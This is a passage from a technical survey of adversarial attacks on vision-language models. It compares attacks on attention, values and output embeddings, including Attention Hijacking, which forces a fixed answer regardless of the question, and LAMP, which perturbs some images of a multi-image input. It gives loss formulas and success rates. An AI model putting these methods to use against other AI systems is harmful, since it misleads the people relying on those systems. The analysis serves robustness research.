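LLaVA-1.5 normally takes its visual features from the encoder's second-to-last layer. If the late group included the last layer, part of the loss covered attention maps that cannot affect the answer. This would explain only part of the late-layer attack's weakness, because the other late layers do contribute to the features. A direct test would optimise a perturbation for each image separately on the middle-layer weights and on the last-layer weights, with the same loss and budget. Without that test, Kim and colleagues' results are evidence against attacking late layers mainly for universal perturbations.

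### How strong an attack on the output can be

For each model, Kim and colleagues also optimised universal perturbations on the encoder's output embedding. Their results suggest that the output is a poor target. On LLaVA-1.5, this attack changed the named object in 26.9% of images, compared with 96.1% for the final VEV-UAP. On VQAv2, a general question-answering test, it lowered the model's score only from 80.0 to 72.1, while VEV-UAP lowered it to 0.3.

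Mei and colleagues got very different results with VEAttack, their cosine-based attack on the patch tokens. It has no attention term and optimises a separate perturbation for each image. At ε = 2/255, an eighth of Kim and colleagues' budget, it lowered the VQAv2 score of LLaVA-1.5-13B from 75.6 to 41.5. Both groups attacked the same type of model with a 13-billion-parameter language model, although their clean scores differ a little. The weakness of the output attack in Kim and colleagues' experiment is therefore little evidence that attacks that adapt to each image are weak.

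Part of the gap may come from the choice of token. Kim and colleagues adapted the output attack from several earlier methods, some of which target the class token and one of which, VEAttack, targets the patch tokens. They do not specify which tokens their version targets. The encoder in Qwen2.5-VL has no class token, so the attack had to target patch features there, and it was much stronger. It lowered the VQAv2 score from 78.8 to 45.7, close to the 42.8 of VEV-UAP. Because the encoder also differs, this result only weakly suggests that attacking values has a much smaller advantage over attacking a well-chosen output target.

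VEAttack leaves little room for improvement on captioning. Averaged over OpenFlamingo-9B and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, CIDEr on COCO fell from 104.8 to 9.8 at ε = 2/255. AttackVLM-ii, which applies a cosine loss to the class token, lowered it only to 36.0. Question answering suffered less. Average accuracy fell from 33.3 to 12.9 on TextVQA and from 66.2 to 39.5 on VQAv2. Mei and colleagues suggest that this is because the language model relies more on the question than on the image when it answers questions. In the attention maps they examined, the output's attention weight on the instruction was 0.47 in question answering and 0.35 in captioning.

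The VEAttack paper also compares VEAttack with attacks that compute gradients through the whole model and use the correct answers. On COCO captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B at ε = 4/255, VEAttack lowered CIDEr to 7.1, a whole-model attack called APGD lowered it to 13.1, and an ensemble of several such attacks lowered it to 3.1. Adding an attention term to VEAttack could therefore lower CIDEr by only 4 more points before matching the ensemble. There is more room for improvement on TextVQA, where VEAttack lowered accuracy to 10.1 and the ensemble lowered it to 0.0.

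The optimiser does not seem to limit VEAttack much. With 10 steps instead of 100, the attack still reduced performance by 84.4%, and 50 steps did about as well as 100. The damage also levelled off at a perturbation budget of about 8/255. If an attention loss helps mainly by guiding the optimiser out of flat regions, as the mathematical analysis suggested it might, it should help less when added to a loss that already works within a few steps.

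### What a weak embedding loss can hide

VEAttack's strength depends heavily on the distance measure and the tokens it covers. Mei and colleagues tested both on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The table shows the scores after each attack, at ε = 2/255 and then at 4/255.

| Embedding loss | COCO, CIDEr | VQAv2, accuracy | POPE, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 74.5 | 84.5 |
| Cosine, patch tokens | 10.8 / 7.1 | 42.9 / 38.4 | 47.5 / 42.8 |
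| Cosine, class token | 43.6 / 25.5 | 56.0 / 50.0 | 69.4 / 59.1 |
| Cosine, both | 22.0 / 10.5 | 46.4 / 42.0 | 59.2 / 46.0 |
| Euclidean, patch tokens | 46.9 / 39.6 | 56.1 / 53.6 | 62.1 / 64.3 |
| K-L divergence, patch tokens | 70.0 / 34.3 | 59.4 / 33.2 | 70.0 / 60.5 |

Replacing cosine with Euclidean distance raised the caption score after the attack from 10.8 to 46.9. Adding the class token to the cosine loss raised it from 10.8 to 22.0, although the loss still covered all the patch tokens. LLaVA does not use the class token, but attacking it takes up part of the same perturbation budget.

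The Euclidean result may be weak because tokens differ in length. Turning a token of length 100 by 10 degrees moves it about 17 units, nearly as far as reversing a token of length 10, which moves it 20 units. A Euclidean loss rewards these changes almost equally. A cosine loss averaged over tokens rewards the reversal much more, and the reversal probably destroys more information. Doubling the budget also helped the Euclidean attack little and slightly weakened its POPE result, so something other than perturbation size must have limited it.

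These differences are large compared with those other studies attribute to attention. Silva and colleagues' combined attack beat their embedding attack, which also used a Euclidean loss, by about 12 CIDEr points on COCO captions, on Mei and colleagues' scale. In Mei and colleagues' tests, a poor choice of distance weakened the attack by 36 points and a poor choice of token weakened it by 33. The models and budgets differ, so these effects cannot simply be subtracted from each other. But an experiment that adds an attention term to a Euclidean loss may be measuring how well attention compensates for a poor distance measure.

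Euclidean losses can still work well in other settings, as EmbedAttack did on DINOv2. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta used the mean squared distance between embeddings to attack Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Granite-Vision-3.2-2B, FastVLM-7B and Phi-3.5-Vision. Between 93.0% and 99.8% of their untargeted attacks succeeded with 50 steps at ε = 0.05 (about 13/255). This budget was more than six times the smaller one in Mei and colleagues' tests, and its size may hide the weakness of the loss.

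Zini and colleagues also used a fairly lenient criterion. A small language model judged whether the description of the attacked image differed in meaning from the description of the original. They do not report how often the judge would find a difference between two descriptions of the same clean image, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

They found it far harder to make a model describe a particular other image than to move an embedding far from its clean position. These targeted attacks minimised the distance to the embedding of a second, randomly chosen image. At ε = 0.05, the success rate was 41.2% on Granite-Vision, 26.4% on FastVLM, 9.2% on Qwen2.5-VL and 2.0% on Phi-3.5. Even at ε = 0.20, which allows clearly visible changes, it was only 1.6% on Phi-3.5. High untargeted success rates therefore show that an attacker can destroy the information in an embedding, but not control it.

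Restricting the attack to the encoder also saves a lot of computation. The encoders contain between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters of these four models. On Qwen2.5-VL, creating one adversarial image took about 100 seconds through the encoder alone, while an attack through the whole model had not succeeded after more than 20 minutes. Adding a loss on the encoder's attention would keep most of this saving, so computation is not a strong argument against it. The value of the attention loss depends on whether it increases the damage once the embedding loss is well chosen.

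### Three losses on the output

*Break the Visual Perception* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) combines three losses in an attack called VT-Attack. All three act on the encoder's output, including the one meant to disrupt the relations between tokens, so the attack does not combine attention and embedding losses.

The feature loss moves each output token away from its clean value, as measured by squared distance or K-L divergence, which compares two distributions.

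For the relation loss, Wang and colleagues cluster the clean tokens with k-means, which groups similar vectors and computes the centre of each group. They choose the number of clusters using a score of how well separated the clusters are. The attack then moves each token away from the centre of its original cluster. They argue that the feature loss alone can change a token but still leave it near its original cluster.

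The semantics loss lowers the similarity between the class token and CLIP's embedding of a caption of the image, so this part of the attack needs a caption and a text encoder.

Suppose a token is the single number 5 and its cluster centre is 4. Moving the token to 3 or to 7 gives the same squared feature loss of 4. The relation loss is 1 for the move to 3 and 9 for the move to 7, so it favours the move that takes the token farther from the cluster. In general, for a clean token v, its centre c and a change d, the squared relation loss is

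‖v + d − c‖² = ‖d‖² + 2d·(v − c) + ‖v − c‖²

The term ‖d‖² is the feature loss, and ‖v − c‖² does not depend on the attack. The relation loss therefore adds only the middle term, which favours changes that move the token directly away from its centre. If a token lies close to its centre, this term is small and the two losses are nearly the same.

The relation loss also does not measure relations between tokens. If the attack moves every token in a cluster by the same large vector, the loss can become very large even though the distances between those tokens have not changed. Wang and colleagues reason that attention groups the tokens into clusters, so breaking the clusters should disrupt this grouping. But the loss has no term for the attention weights, so a successful attack does not show that those weights changed.

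They tested the losses on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with ε = 8/255 and 1,000 steps of PGD. They measured damage by the CLIP score, which is the similarity between the original image and the model's caption for the attacked image. A lower score means more damage.

| Loss | LLaVA | Otter | OpenFlamingo | BLIP-2 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.94 | 30.87 | 31.95 | 30.44 | 31.07 |
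| Semantics | 22.81 | 19.26 | 19.10 | 21.14 | 20.52 |
| Feature | 20.83 | 18.58 | 17.98 | 21.01 | 20.45 |
| Relation | 20.58 | 17.78 | 17.84 | 20.76 | 20.82 |
| Feature and relation | 20.55 | 17.51 | 17.41 | 20.41 | 20.31 |
| All three | 20.33 | 16.76 | 17.48 | 20.32 | 20.47 |

Using all three losses together did the most damage on LLaVA, Otter and BLIP-2, but the gains over the best single loss were small. On LLaVA, the relation loss alone lowered the score by 11.36 points, and adding the other two lowered it by another 0.25. On OpenFlamingo and InstructBLIP, adding the semantics loss made the attack slightly weaker. The small gains are unsurprising because the feature and relation losses are similar.

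Wang and colleagues also judged Otter's answers by hand, using ten prompts for each of three tasks. The average success rate was 78.9% for the feature loss, 79.2% for the relation loss and 81.6% for all three losses together. The semantics loss succeeded on 86.0% of captions but only 31.5% of general questions, where the feature loss reached 69.8%. Lowering the match between an image and its caption apparently leaves intact many details that the model can use to answer other questions.

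The best argument for including the semantics loss is that it fails on different images from the feature and relation losses. Wang and colleagues measured image complexity by the number of regions a segmentation model found. The feature and relation losses became less effective as complexity increased, but the semantics loss did not. Combining the losses can therefore make an attack more reliable across varied images, even if it adds little on average. An attention loss might help in the same way, and average results alone would not show it.

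### VT-Attack against VEAttack

In Mei and colleagues' comparison, VEAttack damaged captions much more than VT-Attack did, even though it took 100 steps and VT-Attack took 1,000. At ε = 2/255, the average CIDEr on COCO was 9.8 after VEAttack and 49.3 after VT-Attack. At the same budget, VEAttack lowered the average VQAv2 score to 39.5, while VT-Attack lowered it to 49.1.

At ε = 4/255, VT-Attack was stronger than VEAttack on VQAv2, with an average score of 26.5 against 36.3. Its lead came entirely from the two LLaVA models, which scored 21.4 and 21.0 under VT-Attack and 38.4 and 37.6 under VEAttack. VEAttack did more damage on OpenFlamingo. VT-Attack's extra steps may have helped, but Mei and colleagues' tests of distance measures suggest another explanation.

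They found that K-L divergence was the weakest loss on VQAv2 at 2/255, leaving a score of 59.4, and the strongest at 4/255, leaving 33.2. VT-Attack, which can use K-L divergence, shows the same pattern. Its score on LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 53.6 to 21.4 when the budget doubled, while VEAttack's fell only from 42.9 to 38.4. Part of VT-Attack's advantage could therefore come from the distance measure rather than from its relation and semantics losses. Running the feature loss alone for the same number of steps would show how much.

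A very low VQAv2 score can also mean that the model has stopped giving sensible answers. The test includes many yes-or-no questions, on which a model that ignores the image can still be right fairly often. VEV-UAP's score of 0.3 on LLaVA-1.5 is too low for a model that gives sensible but uninformed answers, and Kim and colleagues report that the attacked model often produced repetitive or meaningless phrases. An attack may leave the model guessing by removing information from the image, or it may stop the model from answering at all by sending the language model highly unusual inputs, and accuracy alone does not separate these effects.

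### Hiding one region of an image

An attacker who wants to hide one object has more reason to attack both attention and values. *VIP* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) describes such an attack, designed to protect privacy. A person could use it to alter a photograph so that a VLM misses a sensitive object but still describes the rest of the scene.

Let R be the set of tokens for the patches that contain the object. The attack minimises

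Σ A(i, j) + λ Σ ‖V(j)‖

where j runs over the tokens in R and i over all tokens. Both sums also cover every head in a chosen number of layers, starting from the first. The first sum is the attention that the object's patches receive, and the second is the length of their value vectors. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues set λ to 1. They covered one layer for LLaVA-1.5 and 24 layers for InstructBLIP and BLIP-2.

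The two terms reinforce each other because attention multiplies weights by values. Patch j contributes A(i, j)V(j) to the output for token i. If the attack reduces both the weight and the value to 30% of their original size, the contribution falls to 9%. An attack on only the weight or only the value would have to reduce it to 9% for the same effect. The residual connection still carries each patch's own content forward, so the object's own tokens would still represent it even if the contribution were zero.

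The main experiment used 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which each model had correctly detected the marked object. After the attack, Brachemi Meftah and colleagues asked each model whether the object was in the image. The table shows the percentage of images in which the model still detected it. PRM is an earlier attack that lowers the similarity between clean and attacked patch features, and here it was restricted to the patches with the object.

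| Target | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP | BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch features (PRM) | 13.46 | 17.50 | 14.30 |
| Attention weights | 7.00 | 28.60 | 14.10 |
| Values | 58.30 | 10.60 | 10.65 |
| Weights and values | 1.70 | 10.50 | 6.10 |

Attacking the weights and values together worked best on all three models, but the advantage varied. On BLIP-2, it lowered detection by more than 4 points compared with attacking the better single target. On InstructBLIP, attacking the weights as well as the values made practically no difference. On LLaVA-1.5, most of the effect came from attacking the weights, and when only the values were attacked, the model still detected the object in more than half of the images.

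Attacking only one layer of LLaVA-1.5 probably contributed to the poor result for values. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues noticed that the perturbation then tended to blur the object in the image. The model still recognised many of the blurred objects or named related ones, such as "bird" for a hen.

None of the attacks in the table had a limit on pixel changes, so these results may not hold for faint perturbations. With a limit of 20/255, the joint attack left detection at 30.8% on BLIP-2 and 39.6% on InstructBLIP. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues did not repeat the comparison of targets under this limit. Even without a limit, the joint attack did not fully preserve the models' descriptions of the rest of the scene. The similarity between captions before and after the attack was 0.51 on LLaVA-1.5 and 0.30 on the other two models, where 1 means identical meaning. Some of this change was unavoidable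 because the hidden regions covered more than 60% of the average image.

The weight λ had little influence as long as it was positive. On InstructBLIP, detection stayed between 10.1% and 11.1% for values of λ from 0.1 to 5. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues suspect that the value term has a larger gradient because it does not pass through the softmax. That would agree with Lovisotto and colleagues' finding that the value path dominates. However, the two terms also have different units, and nobody measured their gradients.

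The number of layers mattered more. On BLIP-2, detection after the joint attack was 26.0% with one layer, 6.1% with 24 layers and 65.4% with 32 layers. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues explain the failure at 32 layers using the attention maps of clean images. Up to about layer 24, tokens attend mostly to themselves and their neighbours, so each token still represents its own patch. In deeper layers, tokens are less closely tied to their own patches, and suppressing the object's tokens no longer suppresses the object.

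Dilution of the loss, as in VEV-UAP, could also play a part, but the optimiser may have stopped too soon. With 32 layers, the attacked images were almost identical to the originals, with a structural similarity of 0.984 out of 1, compared with 0.893 with 24 layers. The attack finished in 38 seconds on average, compared with 67 with 24 layers. The search stops after a period without progress, so the perturbation may never have grown large enough to hide anything.

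### Attention, values and outputs as targets

VIP gives the clearest reason to attack attention weights and values together, because its goal depends on their product. To hide a patch, an attacker must reduce how much of the patch's content reaches other tokens. An attacker who only wants a wrong caption can use any large change in the features, and suppressing attention to particular patches is one of many ways to cause one.

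For that attacker, none of the experiments shows that attention weights are the best single target. In Kim and colleagues' tests, attacking middle-layer values worked better on all three models, although only by about 5 points on LLaVA-1.5. Attacking the output patch tokens with a cosine loss alone removed over 90% of the average COCO caption score at 2/255. Values and outputs are closely related targets, since both attacks optimize for changes in token content, at different depths.

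Nobody has compared the three under equal conditions. Kim and colleagues tested weights and values separately, and only with universal perturbations. Mei and colleagues tested only losses on the output and the language model. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues combined weights and values, but for one region and without a limit on the perturbation. A fair comparison would start from VEAttack's cosine loss on patch tokens, add a loss on middle-layer weights or values, and optimise a perturbation for each image within the same small budget. Question answering would be a better test than captioning, because more of the score remains after VEAttack for a second loss to reduce.

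## Attacks on the attention between text and image

Suppose a picture shows a red car and a blue bus, and a user asks a VLM what colour the car is. The word "car" has an attention score of 2 for the car patch and 0 for the bus patch, so the softmax gives them weights of about 0.88 and 0.12, and the model answers "red". If a perturbation swaps the two scores, the bus patch gets the larger weight and the model answers "blue", even though both patch tokens may still hold the right colours.

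Attacks on the attention between patches, such as the one Silva and colleagues tested on image encoders, corrupt the patch tokens and therefore the answer to any question a user might ask. An attack on text-to-image attention can leave the patch tokens usable for other questions.

An attacker who changes only the image cannot directly control the words' queries. In the first layer where words attend to the image, the attack can therefore change this attention only by changing the keys, which the model computes from the patch tokens. This means the tokens must change a little, at least in directions that affect the keys. In later layers, the words' representations already contain information from the image, so the attack can change their queries as well.

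### Where the image competes with the text

In a fusion encoder such as ALBEF, the text tokens in each layer first attend to one another and then to the image, as *VQAttack* (2024) describes. The softmax in the second step covers only image tokens, so each text token's attention weights over the image always sum to one. An attacker can shift a text token's attention from one patch to another, but cannot reduce its total attention to the image.

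A LLaVA-type model has no such separate step. For each word of the answer, the model divides its attention among the image tokens, the question and the words already written. An attacker can therefore change how much the model relies on the image, as well as which patches it attends to. The same is true of older single-stream models such as ViLT, which pass words and image patches through one shared transformer.

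### Relevance scores as weights

Guan, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the Robustness of Vision-Language Pretrained Models*, attacked both kinds of fusion. Their attack, JMTFA, perturbs the image and replaces words in the question. A relevance score determines what it changes. The score is each attention weight multiplied by the gradient of the model's output with respect to that weight. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 scores 0.1, while a weight of 0.1 with a gradient of 2 scores 0.2, so a connection with less attention can rank higher. JMTFA sets negative scores to zero, averages over heads and multiplies the results across layers. For models with cross-attention, it also includes scores from those layers, so the relevance of an image region depends on the question.

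JMTFA multiplies the image features by these scores and uses PGD to suppress the features that contribute most to the correct answer. For the text, it ranks the words by relevance and replaces up to three of them with substitutes from the language model BERT.

This report classes JMTFA as an attack on features that uses attention to choose its targets, because its loss does not specify any particular change in the attention map. Attention does shift in Guan and colleagues' examples, for instance from a pair of doors to a car, but as a by-product.

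They tested it on 5,000 questions from VQAv2 and on 1,000 items from VSR, where the model judges whether a statement about the position of objects is true. The natural comparison is Co-Attack, the embedding attack from *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (2022). The table also includes ordinary PGD on the image combined with BERT-Attack, the word-replacement method that JMTFA builds on. Success rates are percentages of the questions the model had answered correctly.

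| Attack | ViLT, VQA | VisualBERT, VQA | LXMERT, VQA | VLE, VQA | ViLT, VSR | VisualBERT, VSR | LXMERT, VSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Attack | 51.05 | 69.60 | 69.79 | 68.29 | 36.39 | 27.14 | 39.18 |
| PGD and BERT-Attack | 78.44 | 73.10 | 94.34 | 64.43 | 31.42 | 34.86 | 50.36 |
| JMTFA | 85.52 | 76.49 | 80.20 | 88.27 | 59.30 | 53.00 | 53.97 |
| JMTFA with a distance term | 89.02 | 70.19 | 94.48 | 95.50 | 91.90 | 90.40 | 91.20 |

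JMTFA beats Co-Attack, the embedding attack, in every comparison, by 7 to 34 points. That lead is weak evidence that targeting attention helps, because JMTFA also uses the model's output to find the features behind the correct answer, and Co-Attack does not. PGD with BERT-Attack, which has no attention weighting, comes much closer to JMTFA on several models and beats it by 14 points on LXMERT. Guan and colleagues did not run JMTFA without the relevance weights, which would have isolated the weights' effect. The perturbation budgets also differ, at 8/255 for most models and 14/255 for VLE.

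On VSR, JMTFA's success rates of 53% to 59% are close to what guessing would produce, since a model that has lost all information about the picture still gets about half of the true-or-false statements right. The version with a distance term, which also pushes the prediction away from the correct label, reaches 90% to 92%, so it must be steering the model towards the wrong answer. The distance term was not tested alone, so it is unknown how much the relevance weights contribute to this result.

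Attacking both image and text helps about as much as combining two unrelated attacks would. On ViLT, changing the image misled the model on 57.98% of questions, and changing three words misled it on 50.95%. If the two attacks succeeded independently, at least one would work on 79.4% of questions, while JMTFA misled the model on 85.52%. On LXMERT, the expected rate is 82.0% and the measured rate is 84.14% (a second table gives 80.20%). On VLE, the measured rate is slightly below the expected one. The interaction between image and text that motivates JMTFA therefore adds at most about six percentage points.

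Some of the attack's successes may not be model errors. Five students rated from 0 to 1 how well the altered questions kept their original meaning, and the average scores were between 0.42 and 0.60. Guan and colleagues take this to mean that the questions are largely indistinguishable, but with scores this low, some replacements probably changed the correct answer.

### Making the model ignore the question

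An attacker can optimise an image to raise the probability that a VLM gives a chosen answer to a particular question, but the attack usually fails when the user asks something else. In *Attention Hijacking*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason in the language model's attention. As PGD optimised the image, some heads in the middle layers of InternVL-2.5 shifted their attention from the question to the image. When the question changed, this shift persisted in the case where the attack still worked and broke down in the one where it failed.

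Their attack enforces this shift directly. For a head h in layer l and a word y of the target answer, let ρ be the average attention that y gives an image token divided by the average it gives a token of the question. The attention loss is

L_attn = Σ max(0, r − ρ(l, h, y))²

summed over the words of the target answer and the chosen heads in all layers. Wang and colleagues set r to 1.5. A head with a ratio of 0.5 contributes a penalty of 1, and a head that has reached 1.5 contributes nothing, so the optimiser can turn to other heads. They apply the loss to a random 40% of the heads and add it with equal weight to the usual loss on the target answer.

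The threshold is stricter than it seems because the ratio compares average attention per token. With 500 image tokens and 20 question tokens, a ratio of 1.5 means the image as a whole receives 37.5 times as much attention as the question.

Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for the design. When the question changes, the target word's lead over its strongest rival changes by at most a constant times the total attention on the question, so the question's wording can matter less when that attention is lower. They treat the model as a single attention step and as approximately linear, so the argument motivates the loss but doesn't guarantee that the attack works. The question may also affect a word of the answer indirectly, through the earlier answer words it attends to.

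The main test used 100 harmless image-question pairs from the VLGuard dataset, five target answers such as "Hello, Good morning." and a budget of 16/255. It paired each attacked image with the original question, five rephrasings and five unrelated questions. An attack succeeded only if the model produced the target answer character for character. The baselines optimise the target answer without an attention term, and VMA does so with Adam. Each cell gives the success rate in per cent for the original, rephrased and unrelated questions.

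| Attack | LLaVA-1.5 | InternVL-2.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | DeepSeek-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 69.2 / 52.0 / 23.8 | 92.8 / 34.1 / 3.5 | 26.8 / 12.2 / 1.6 | 96.4 / 83.1 / 29.6 |
| VMA | 98.8 / 51.2 / 8.6 | 94.4 / 3.5 / 0.1 | 85.6 / 15.0 / 0.3 | 98.0 / 19.2 / 0.1 |
| Attention Hijacking | 98.0 / 86.0 / 67.4 | 97.8 / 97.1 / 95.7 | 88.0 / 79.0 / 66.2 | 98.0 / 89.0 / 64.5 |

On the original question, Attention Hijacking performed about the same as VMA. Its advantage appeared when the question changed and was largest for unrelated questions. A third baseline, PGD with momentum, performed much like plain PGD. The pattern was the same on images from VQAv2, where Attention Hijacking succeeded on 59% to 87% of unrelated questions and PGD on 4% to 25%.

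These totals do not show that attention is responsible, because Attention Hijacking, unlike the baselines, also optimises over three wordings of the question at once and shrinks the step size during the attack. Wang and colleagues removed each component in turn on InternVL-2.5, with "Sorry, I cannot assist with it" as the target answer and the same budget throughout.

| Variant | Original | Rephrased | Unrelated |
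|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 80.0 | 22.8 | 1.2 |
| PGD with several wordings | 85.0 | 30.4 | 12.2 |
| Attention Hijacking, full | 100 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| without several wordings | 100 | 99.3 | 96.0 |
| without shrinking steps | 90.0 | 86.7 | 74.7 |
| without the attention term | 100 | 90.7 | 14.0 |

The attention term accounts for almost all of the attack's success on unrelated questions, raising it from 14.0% to 99.6%. On rephrased questions it adds only 9 points. The attack without it already reaches 90.7% on these, three times the rate of PGD with several wordings, so most of the gain over PGD comes from better optimisation. Few other experiments on VLMs show such a large benefit from adding an attention loss at an equal budget, though here the attention loss is added to a loss on the output, not on the embeddings. The attention term would be of little use alone, since it does not make the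 target answer more probable.

One could object that the extra wordings were all rephrasings of the original question. The attack without the attention term was never optimised on unrelated questions, so there was no reason to expect it to work on them. Adding a few unrelated questions to the optimisation might achieve much of the same effect without the attention term, and would be a stronger baseline. However, adding questions slows the attack more than adding the attention term does. The attention term alone makes each step about 12% slower than a PGD step, while the full attack with three wordings takes 3.5 times as long.

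The weight of the attention term hardly matters above a low minimum. On unrelated questions, a weight of 0.01 was enough for 88.8% success, while 0.001 gave 23.4%. Wang and colleagues also tried three alternative forms of the term and report that all of them improve on the baselines, but the results varied greatly. Maximising the ratio without a threshold reached 93.3% on unrelated questions. A loss that pulled each word's attention towards an even spread over the image tokens reached only 20.0%, and on rephrased questions it scored 70.6%, 20 points worse than using no attention term. Requiring an even spread is much stricter than requiring more attention to the image, and it may conflict with producing the target answer if the model needs to attend to particular tokens. The same kind of conflict weakened the combined attacks on image classifiers.

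Wang and colleagues also tested the loss on one layer at a time. Early and middle layers of the language model gave better results on new questions than late ones, but applying the loss to all layers worked best. In the encoder attack VEV-UAP, by contrast, averaging over all layers weakened the loss. The threshold may explain this difference, because once a head reaches it, more of the budget is available for the other heads.

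Even at 4/255, a quarter of the usual perturbation budget, the attack succeeded on 73.6% of unrelated questions. Image processing weakens it, and JPEG compression reduced its success rate from 99.6% to 62.0% at the full budget. The attack also transfers poorly to other models, which is consistent with its objective being tied to one model's layers and heads.

Attention Hijacking makes the answer depend so heavily on the image that the question no longer affects it, rather than making words attend to the wrong patches as in the car and bus example. This suits an attacker who wants one fixed response. For an attacker who wants any wrong answer, making the model ignore the question would be only one of many ways to get it, so Attention Hijacking offers little evidence about that case.

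### Infecting the other images

Some VLMs accept several images at once and answer questions that require comparing them. *LAMP* (Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who can alter only some of these images, for example by posting advertisements on a web page that a model later processes. The attacker learns two universal perturbations with a budget of 12/255 on one model, Mantis-CLIP, using 17,000 training examples.

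The objective has five terms, all computed in the language model. One lowers the probability of the correct answer, and one moves the hidden states (the vectors that tokens carry between layers) away from their clean values. The second is an embedding loss in a broad sense, although it does not act on the encoder's output. The other three act on attention:

- The distance term makes the attention maps differ from the clean ones. It averages the maps over heads and applies a relaxed Hausdorff distance, which matches each element of one map to its nearest counterpart in the other and then takes one of the largest gaps.
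- The contagion term raises the attention that clean images and text give to the perturbed images, so that content from the perturbed images spreads.
- The index term lowers the attention that image tokens give to labels such as "image 1", so that the attack depends less on the order of the images.

The Hausdorff distance compares the maps as sets, so it can increase when an attack creates new attention patterns but not when it swaps existing ones between tokens. If an attack swapped the patterns of two tokens, the distance would be zero because every pattern would still have an identical counterpart, even though both tokens would now attend to different content.

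The longer version of *LAMP* (2026) adds the terms one by one. These are the success rates in per cent on Mantis-CLIP for three multi-image tests.

| Terms | Mantis-Eval | NLVR2 | BLINK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 59.55 | 30.66 | 64.68 |
| + hidden states | 63.68 | 36.55 | 69.68 |
| + attention distance | 68.66 | 44.35 | 74.34 |
| + contagion | 71.88 | 50.47 | 80.86 |
| + index | 73.43 | 52.73 | 84.86 |

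The three attention terms together add 10 to 16 points to an attack that already targets the output and the hidden states. Ishmam and colleagues also removed terms one at a time from the version without the index term. On Mantis-Eval, each removal weakened the attack by 3 to 5 points, which is at most about ten questions, since the test has only 217. On the two larger tests, removing the contagion term weakened the attack by about 6 points, while removing any other term lowered it by 3 or less.

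One variant in this test drops the output term and keeps the hidden states, the attention distance and contagion. It reached 67.12% on Mantis-Eval, 48.56% on NLVR2 and 78.90% on BLINK, all well above the variant with only the output and hidden-state terms, which uses the right answer but ignores attention. The variant without the output term comes closest to a combined attack on attention and embeddings in a language model. No variant in the ablations uses the attention terms alone or the hidden states alone, so they do not show whether combining the two works better than either alone.

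Ishmam and colleagues tested the contagion term more directly by optimising perturbations for it alone. Clean tokens then gave the perturbed images more attention, but they report attention weights for this test, not success rates. In the full attack, they also measured how much attention clean tokens gave to perturbed tokens with very different hidden states. Adding contagion raised this index from 0.14 to 0.31 and success on Mantis-Eval from 61.1% to 73.4%. However, the main ablation gives 70.32% for the attack without contagion, so the benefit on Mantis-Eval is either about 12 points or about 3.

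In the language models used here, tokens can attend only to earlier tokens. Perturbations on the first two images can therefore spread to all later images, while perturbations on the last two can reach only the text that follows. Perturbing the first two images worked best, but perturbing the last two was only slightly less effective. Most of the damage probably comes from the question and answer tokens attending to the perturbed images, and less from those images affecting later ones.

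*LAMP* reports a cosine similarity of 0.0032 between the gradient of the contagion term and that of the other terms, as evidence that they barely interfere. For a perturbation of 336 × 336 × 3 values, unrelated directions typically have a similarity of around ±0.002. The terms are neither opposed nor aligned, but they still compete for the same perturbation budget.

LAMP succeeded in 75.8% of cases on average across seven models and five tests, compared with 56.3% for the best earlier attack. Its success rate was higher on models it had never used, such as Qwen-VL-Chat (79.9%), than on Mantis-CLIP, which it had used (71.9%). This is unusual for a transferred attack. If the success rate counts every wrong answer, including those the model would have given without an attack, weaker models would look easier to attack than they are. Comparisons between attack variants on the same model would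 not have this problem.

### Attention sinks

A softmax has to distribute all of its weight, even when a token has nothing useful to attend to. Language models often put the surplus on a few tokens with little content, called attention sinks. The first token is often a sink, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage in the Eyes*, studied sinks that appear within a VLM's answer. Such a token shows up as a bright column in the attention map because all later tokens attend strongly to it. In answers from LLaVA-1.5, up to 73.5% of these sinks were punctuation, articles and similar tokens.

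Sentences after the sink matched the image less well than sentences before it, as measured by CLIP. Wang and colleagues suspect that the training data causes this. The answers in that data tend to describe the image first and then add summaries or associations that the image does not support. The sink would then mark the change from description to additions, and stand in for the image in the second part.

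Their attack tries to create sinks by perturbing the image. At each step, the model writes a description. The attack then looks for the token of that description whose hidden state in a middle layer is most similar to the average hidden state of the image and the prompt, since real sinks have this property. An attention loss trains the later words to attend to the chosen token, and a second loss raises its similarity to the input up to a set level. The minimised sum is

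L = L_attn + α · max(0, σ − similarity)

Wang and colleagues call the second part an embedding loss, but it has a different purpose from the embedding losses on encoders. It pulls one word's hidden state towards the average of the input and has no term for how far the image features have moved.

The attention loss is a cross-entropy. If a later word gives the chosen token the attention weight a, the loss is in effect −log a, and its gradient with respect to the token's score is a − 1. The gradient's magnitude is therefore close to its maximum of 1 when the token receives almost no attention, so the logarithm avoids the saturation that Lovisotto and colleagues blamed for the weakness of other attention losses.

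Wang and colleagues attacked InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA-1.5 and Shikra with budgets of 2/255, 5/255 and 8/255. They used GPT-4 to check each sentence of the models' descriptions against human annotations. Invented content accounted for up to 75.74% of the words in a description, and larger budgets produced more of it. The descriptions did not get longer, so length does not explain the increase.

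The 75.74% figure is a maximum, and it includes content the model would have invented about the clean picture. It also comes from the combined objective, so it cannot be divided between the two losses. The perturbation affects the answer only through the image encoder, and an attack that damages the patch tokens could cause invented content without a sink. One could separate the two causes by comparing this attack with an embedding attack that moves the patch tokens equally far, and measuring which produces more invented content after the sink.

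## Attention maps measured after attacks, and defences that repair them

Attacks often change a model's attention even when their loss has no attention term. If the changed attention causes the wrong answer, protecting attention should protect the model, and an attacker has a good reason to target it. If the change only accompanies the wrong answer, a loss on attention can help an attacker only indirectly. Three studies examined attention after attacks without an attention term.

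### Attention after attacks that do not target it

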